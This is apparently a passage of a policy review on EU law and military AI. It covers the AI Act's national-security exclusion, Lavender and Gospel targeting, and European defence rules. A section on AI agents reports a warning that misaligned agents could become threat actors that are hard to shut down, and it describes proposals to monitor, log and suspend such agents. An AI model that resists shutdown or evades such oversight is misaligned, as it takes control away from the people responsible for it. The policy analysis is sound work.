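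The judges rejected this, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020). They held that the directive covers any law that obliges telecoms companies to process data, even for national security. This means governments may not order companies to store everyone's data as a routine precaution, or to hand it all over to intelligence agencies.

The Court allowed some mass surveillance. A state that faces a serious threat to national security may order companies to keep everyone's data for as long as strictly necessary, and may analyse the data automatically. The threat must be genuine and either present or foreseeable, and a court or independent body must be able to review the order. The state may collect a person's data in real time only if it has a valid reason to suspect that the person is involved in terrorism.

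Vogiatzoglou writes that the AI Act's exclusion "arguably" conflicts with this ruling. She reads the ruling as exempting only activities that governments carry out without private companies, while the Act excludes national security systems "regardless of the type of entity" involved. She considers the Court's case law part of the EU's primary law, which overrides the Act. In *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance*, Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou (2024) call the exclusion contrary to the case law without the qualification "arguably".

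Their argument is strongest for data protection. The governments in 2020 were trying to escape a directive that already regulated telecoms companies, and the ruling would stop a state from using the AI Act's exclusion for the same purpose. It is less clear that the EU must apply the Act's own rules to an intelligence service's contractor. Legislators can normally decide what a new law covers, and declining to regulate something is different from letting a state ignore an existing rule.

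Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou also criticise the Court's approach for making the protection of individuals depend on whether a private company takes part. EU law may not apply when a government buys spyware such as Pegasus and runs it itself, although this is far more intrusive than storing phone records. They would apply EU fundamental rights law according to who is affected, not who carries out the surveillance. Under their approach, an intelligence service that ran its own facial recognition cameras would have to respect EU fundamental rights.

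During the negotiations, civil society groups had asked for a method close to the Court's. In an open letter published by Amnesty International (2023), they accepted that national security could sometimes justify restricting rights, but wanted authorities to assess each exception case by case.

### Risk tiers, licences and export controls

In 2024 Csernatoni proposed an EU framework for dual-use and military AI that would draw on the AI Act's risk tiers. She did not say which uses would go in which tier or who would enforce the rules. She did call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which would presumably form the top tier.

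The Act's tiers would need different criteria to apply to weapons, because they sort systems by potential harm to health, safety and rights, and weapons are meant to do harm. Military tiers might instead depend on how much control a person keeps, whether the system helps to choose targets, and how badly an error could affect civilians. Software that schedules truck repairs would then face few duties, while software that ranks people as possible targets would face many.

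In 2025, Csernatoni made more specific proposals: common criteria for identifying AI systems with possible military or security uses, clearer risk tiers and licensing rules, and the same export controls and end-use screening (checking who will use a product and for what) in every member state. She also called for capability assessments, reporting channels and protection against unauthorised access to powerful models. The AI Act already requires much of this last group from providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk.

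The EU also has a law on dual-use exports, Regulation (EU) 2021/821, which requires companies to have a licence to export items on a common list from the EU. The list includes software and technical knowledge. Sending a listed program abroad electronically counts as an export.

National authorities can also require a licence for unlisted items that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or serve a military purpose in a country under an arms embargo. Another provision covers unlisted surveillance technology that a foreign buyer may use for internal repression or serious human rights violations. Separate rules govern exports of goods made specifically for military use.

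Her proposal would still add to the existing rules. When she wrote, the common list had no general entry for AI models, and national authorities decided on most licences, so two countries could treat similar exports differently. The EU also has a much firmer legal basis for export controls than for rules on armed forces, because the treaties give it exclusive power over trade policy.

But export controls would not fill the gap she described in 2024. They restrict what European companies sell outside the EU, and most dual-use items can move freely between member states, so the controls would not limit how the French or German army uses AI.

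### Whether the Act holds back European armies

Other critics fear the Act will affect armies too much. *The EU AI Act could hurt military innovation in Europe* (2024), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that the exclusion will not fully protect armed forces because so much AI is dual-use. If the Act makes it harder for companies to develop useful civilian systems, armies will later have fewer to adapt. CEPA, another Washington think tank, expects the required conformity assessments to be cumbersome, especially for small companies. Finabel (2025) wants the EU to combine civilian and defence research after four decades of mostly civilian programmes, and warns against over-regulation.

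Csernatoni replies that Europe's main problems are a shortage of money, fragmented markets and dependence on foreign technology. She cites the 2024 report on EU competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, to show that the EU attracted $8 billion in venture capital for AI in 2023, compared with $68 billion in the United States and $15 billion in China. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold nearly 70 per cent of the European cloud market, and the largest European provider holds 2 per cent. She also points out that the Act imposes no heavy obligations on most AI systems.

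The timing supports her, since the funding gap existed before the Act became law and the Act cannot have caused much of it. But European regulation in general could still have contributed to it. Draghi himself blamed inconsistent and restrictive regulation for much of Europe's weak competitiveness, and Csernatoni concedes that Europe's reputation for strict rules deters founders and investors, "whether justified or not".

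In 2023 Csernatoni worried that EU funding was making a militaristic idea of innovation seem legitimate. By 2025 she was arguing that Europe needs both civilian and military AI to remain secure, and that failing to build a credible defence with AI would have worse consequences than building one. She describes the AI Act's exclusion of military and national security uses as partly a concession to governments that want freedom in these areas, even where that conflicts with the EU's human-centric ideals.

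Her examples of European progress include Helsing, a German company whose software is used in drone targeting systems in Ukraine, and its partnership with Mistral. Both companies grew while the EU was negotiating and introducing the Act, which counts against the strongest versions of the CNAS and CEPA warnings. However, their growth does not properly test those warnings, because the high-risk duties that would burden dual-use suppliers most do not apply yet.

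Vogiatzoglou agrees that the boundary between civilian and security uses creates difficulties for companies, but she blames the exclusion. She considers the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and security very basic, and argues that exempting national security fragments the market and adds legal uncertainty. If she is right, a supplier to both police and intelligence services would be better off with one set of rules.

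## Her writing of 2026 on AI in war, cyber operations and defence funding

After writing mainly about regulation and investment in 2025, Csernatoni wrote more in 2026 about how armed forces use AI and which of their practices Europe should avoid copying.

### Wartime practices in a Europe at peace

In January 2026 she discussed military AI with Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, in *Is Europe Ready for AI-Driven War?*, an episode of Carnegie Europe's podcast Europe Inside Out. Csernatoni mainly argued that AI has moved from supporting military decisions to structuring them. It used to help analysts with long-term planning, but now it helps select targets, ranks threats, merges sensor data and coordinates drones, and it can cut the time for a decision to seconds. An officer may still choose, but from options that software has already picked and ordered.

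She said much military AI is brittle and depends on people working around its faults, and she did not expect machines to take over. She worried more that soldiers would trust AI too much and organise their work around its pace. Dorsey called this "algorithmic distancing". Long-range weapons had already moved soldiers away from the battlefield, and AI now moves them away from the decision.

Start-ups, engineers and volunteers in Ukraine adapt cheap systems every week, sometimes every day, because the country's survival is at stake. The European Commission wants some of the same agility and willingness to take risks in what it calls "new defence". But the EU is not at war, and Csernatoni fears that it will make emergency practices normal without the legal and social safeguards they need. She accepts that Europe has to rearm, and wants a public debate about how it does so and who profits.

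She named no European army that has dropped a safeguard in this way. A government that fears an attack could also reply that it has to learn before a war how to produce and update weapons quickly, since Ukraine had to learn this while at war. But rapid updates create a legal problem. If a weapon's software changes every week, the legal review done before its first use soon covers a version no longer in use.

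Although the last part of the discussion was about Europe's role in regulating AI, neither speaker mentioned the AI Act. Csernatoni talked mostly about industrial policy and democratic oversight. Dorsey made the more practical proposal that, before buying a system, governments should make suppliers prove it complies with the state's legal obligations. She said European states are clients of American defence companies, not friends, and can take their business elsewhere. They could put such a condition into their contracts without any new EU law, but each buyer would decide how strictly to apply it, and a ministry in a hurry could waive it.

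### Lavender, Gospel and the twenty-second review

In *The Fog of AI War* (April 2026), Csernatoni explains how a human check can exist and still achieve nothing. Commanders used to have too little information, but AI now gives them too much, producing scores and lists of targets faster than anyone can assess them. A person still approves the strike, but has no time to confirm the target's identity or judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. She compares this person to a signature on a document, which is legally traceable but doesn't affect the content.

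Her main evidence is two Israeli systems used in Gaza. Lavender scored tens of thousands of Palestinian men using surveillance data, and analysts reportedly spent an average of twenty seconds on each recommendation, largely to confirm that the target was male. Gospel recommended buildings and other infrastructure as targets. It produced 200 in under two weeks, while officers might previously have produced 50 in a year.

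The Lavender figures come from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call published it in April 2024. The twenty seconds came from the officers' testimony, so "average" makes the figure sound more like a measurement than it is. The officers also said the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The Gospel comparison matches an estimate that Tal Mimran, an Israeli legal scholar who had worked on targeting for the government, gave the American broadcaster NPR in December 2023.

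The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that attacking it was lawful. A statement of the rules does not settle the matter, because the officers were describing what they did in practice. Csernatoni's argument depends on how long and how carefully people checked Lavender's output, whether or not Lavender counts as AI. Records of those checks would be much better evidence than either account.

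She goes too far when she writes that responsibility is divided among developers, officials, operators and commanders until it "disappears". As Dorsey pointed out in January, a commander who decides to use a system is answerable for its effects, and diplomats at the UN are converging on language under which only humans can bear responsibility. AI does make it harder to prove who was at fault. If a strike kills the wrong family, the cause could be old data, a badly chosen threshold or an officer who did not look, and investigators may be unable to tell which.

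### Slow targeting and fast air defence

Csernatoni proposes keeping some targeting cycles slow on purpose. Military doctrine would treat the time a person needs to evaluate and overrule a recommendation as an advantage rather than a delay to remove. She also wants enforceable European red lines at every stage, from design and development through procurement and export controls to doctrine.

She grants that slow decisions would be disastrous in air defence. During Iranian missile attacks, Israeli command systems decided in real time which American or Israeli interceptor should engage which missile, to avoid wasting interceptors. A committee could not do this by hand. She gives two more examples of useful military AI. Software retrained on classified battlefield data has helped Ukrainian drones engage more targets. The American LUCAS attack drone, first used in combat against Iran in February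 2026, recognises objects instead of relying on fixed satellite coordinates. She writes that this makes it more precise and less harmful to civilians than the Iranian Shahed drone on which it is based, but she gives no figures.

These concessions are compatible with her proposal because she asks only for "some" slow cycles. Defenders have minutes at most to intercept an incoming missile, and any delay endangers the people below, whereas a planned strike on a man at home can usually wait. A rule could therefore require a pause before attacks on people and buildings, but not before intercepting missiles.

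Other cases are harder. Air defence can also kill the wrong people, as in 2003, when American Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter, killing three airmen. A mobile rocket launcher parked in a town may drive away within minutes. It may fire again if the army pauses before striking, but a rushed strike may hit people living nearby. An enemy that never pauses would have an advantage here, and Csernatoni expects adversaries to field systems that allow this whatever democracies decide. She does not say where she would draw her red lines in these cases.

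As with her 2024 proposals, the EU has no power to impose much of this on national armies. The deliberate pause would do the most to prevent reviews that last only twenty seconds, but it depends most on national governments because it is a matter of doctrine.

### Two logics and an awaited security strategy

In June, Csernatoni (2026) complained in *Europe Needs a Strategy for Its Turn to New Defense Tech* that Brussels regulates civilian AI to protect fundamental rights but focuses on speeding up innovation when it builds up its defence industry. The products overlap, since a model that automates office work can also help with intelligence analysis or targeting.

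Separate rules for civilian and military AI can be justified, since weapons raise questions that office software does not, but they cause problems when a product moves from one field to the other. Csernatoni wants more such movement. She calls for "strategic conversion", meaning turning commercial breakthroughs into military equipment and bringing defence research back into the civilian economy. She adds that Europe should not turn every start-up, laboratory and data space into a defence asset, but does not say who would decide which ones to include. More conversion would also create more dual-use products, and therefore more disputes about where the AI Act applies.

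She hoped that the EU's next security strategy would settle the purpose of its turn to defence technology. She wanted it to describe the wars Europe is preparing for, the limits it wants to keep and the human judgement it wants to protect. She also wanted it to identify where Europe needs its own computing power and AI models, and where it can rely on trusted partners. She cited estimates that the EU imports around 80 per cent of its digital infrastructure, but considered self-sufficiency neither affordable nor desirable.

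In *New European security strategy*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, Tóthová (2026) expected the strategy in the third quarter of 2026. The EU had still not presented it at the beginning of September, around the time the journal Visegrad Insight published Speck's commentary *What the European Security Strategy Should Be About?*, so there was no text on AI yet to compare with Csernatoni's questions.

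According to OSW (2026), a Warsaw research institute, the strategy will have no legal force, although the Commission could use it to justify new laws on the defence industry, supply chains and the market power of large digital platforms. Even a firm passage on human judgement would therefore not oblige any army to change its procedures. Csernatoni also reports resistance from several governments, which insist that decisions about military capabilities belong to them and to NATO.

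### AI agents and the limits of approval before sale

Her July paper, *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), deals with AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps and use other software with little supervision. Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that the exclusion matters greatly for such agents because some of the most consequential autonomous cyber capabilities may emerge in the military and intelligence services.

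Their own leading example came from a civilian company, the American AI developer Anthropic. In April 2026 it decided not to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the general public, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to selected companies that maintain critical software, and in June to another 150 organisations in fifteen countries. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the model was the first to complete a 32-step simulated intrusion, though it struggled against a well-defended network.

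Csernatoni and Pawlak make the gap look wider than it is because they do not discuss the Act's systemic-risk duties, which would apply to such a model if its provider supplied it commercially in the EU. But they are right about the gap for cyber systems that an intelligence service builds on the model for its own use. The EU's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, also excludes public bodies that work in defence and national security.

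The paper's other legal argument is that testing an AI agent once is not enough. Regulators can expect an ordinary product to keep behaving as it did when tested, but an agent's behaviour depends on the data it encounters and the tools it can use, so a system that passes an assessment today may be less safe next month. Csernatoni and Pawlak therefore want organisations that use agents to monitor them continuously, limit what they can access, log their actions and be able to suspend them. They also want the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to lead the exchange of incident reports. They mention a bug that made Microsoft's Copilot assistant summarise customers' confidential emails for weeks, which the company confirmed in February 2026.

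The AI Act already contains some of this. The provider of a high-risk system must keep monitoring it after the sale and repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification, and a deployer must stop using the system if it presents a serious risk. But these duties do not apply yet, and they cover only high-risk uses. An office assistant that reads emails is not normally high-risk, so the argument is strongest for everyday business software.

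This proposal is harder to apply to armed forces, which would be unlikely to send ENISA the logs of their cyber operations. Csernatoni and Pawlak also want political approval and a written risk assessment before any high-risk deployment. That suits armed forces better, because a government could require both internally without disclosing secrets. The paper also calls for international red lines against autonomous cyber operations that target hospitals, civilian critical infrastructure or the command systems for nuclear weapons.

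In this paper, Csernatoni takes the loss of human control more seriously than before. In 2024 she treated extinction risk as part of a narrative, and in January she still dismissed superintelligence as science fiction. In July she and Pawlak warned that misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its makers did not intend, could help turn tools into "semi-independent threat actors" that are hard to shut down. They were writing about cyberspace, not human survival, but the mechanism is close to the one Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues described in 2023.

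### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute and European dependence

In February 2026 the US defence secretary demanded unrestricted military use of Anthropic's Claude models and threatened to end a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance within the United States or fully autonomous lethal targeting. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk and within hours gave OpenAI a military contract.

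Anthropic challenged the decision with mixed success. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

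Csernatoni and Pawlak conclude that European users need their own contract conditions and controls and should not rely on American providers' safeguards, because the US government can press companies to relax them. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon only partly supports this, since the company kept its two conditions and lost the customer. But the Pentagon quickly found another supplier, which shows how little one company's refusal may change.

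The court's reasoning fits her concern about dependence better. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A European ministry that uses an American model has the same reason to worry, and a foreign government can also give its supplier orders.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The order concerned foreign nationals, but in practice all customers lost access. The paper, dated 6 July, describes the suspension as current, but it had ended on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but that would be a long time for an army or a hospital whose systems relied on the models.

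The European Commission responded to part of the problem that same week with its *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, which aims to support the safe use of AI and strengthen Europe's cybersecurity. The Euronews headline *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) refers to the weakness that Csernatoni and Pawlak had described a day earlier.

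### Existing limits on military AI in Europe

In her 2026 pieces, Csernatoni says little about the rules and principles that European armed forces already have for AI. The European Defence Fund has a binding rule in Regulation (EU) 2021/697, which bars it from paying for the development of lethal autonomous weapons that strike people without any possibility of meaningful human control over the choice of targets and the decision to attack. The Fund may still finance early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures. The Commission also screens proposals for ethical problems.

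This is close to one of the red lines she asks for, but it would not stop another system like Lavender. The regulation requires only that human control be possible, and giving an officer twenty seconds to approve a target would formally meet that requirement. Software that recommends targets may not count as a weapon. The condition also applies only to projects that the Fund supports, so a government that pays for a weapon itself can ignore it.

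The European Defence Agency's May 2025 white paper, *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, offers governments and manufacturers guidance on making military AI reliable, testable and compatible with law and ethics. The guidance is not binding, because the agency cannot give orders to national armies.

In 2021, NATO's members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. Governability includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles apply throughout a system's life, much as Csernatoni wants her red lines to. Of the 27 EU countries, 23 belong to NATO, but the principles are political commitments that no court can enforce.

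Some countries have their own policies. In France, the defence ministry's ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons in 2021 but accepted weapons with some autonomous functions under human command. A minister can turn such a policy into orders that bind soldiers, and a later minister can withdraw those orders without asking parliament.

Of these four, only the Defence Fund's condition is binding EU law. International humanitarian law is binding too, but it sets no minimum time for reviewing a target.
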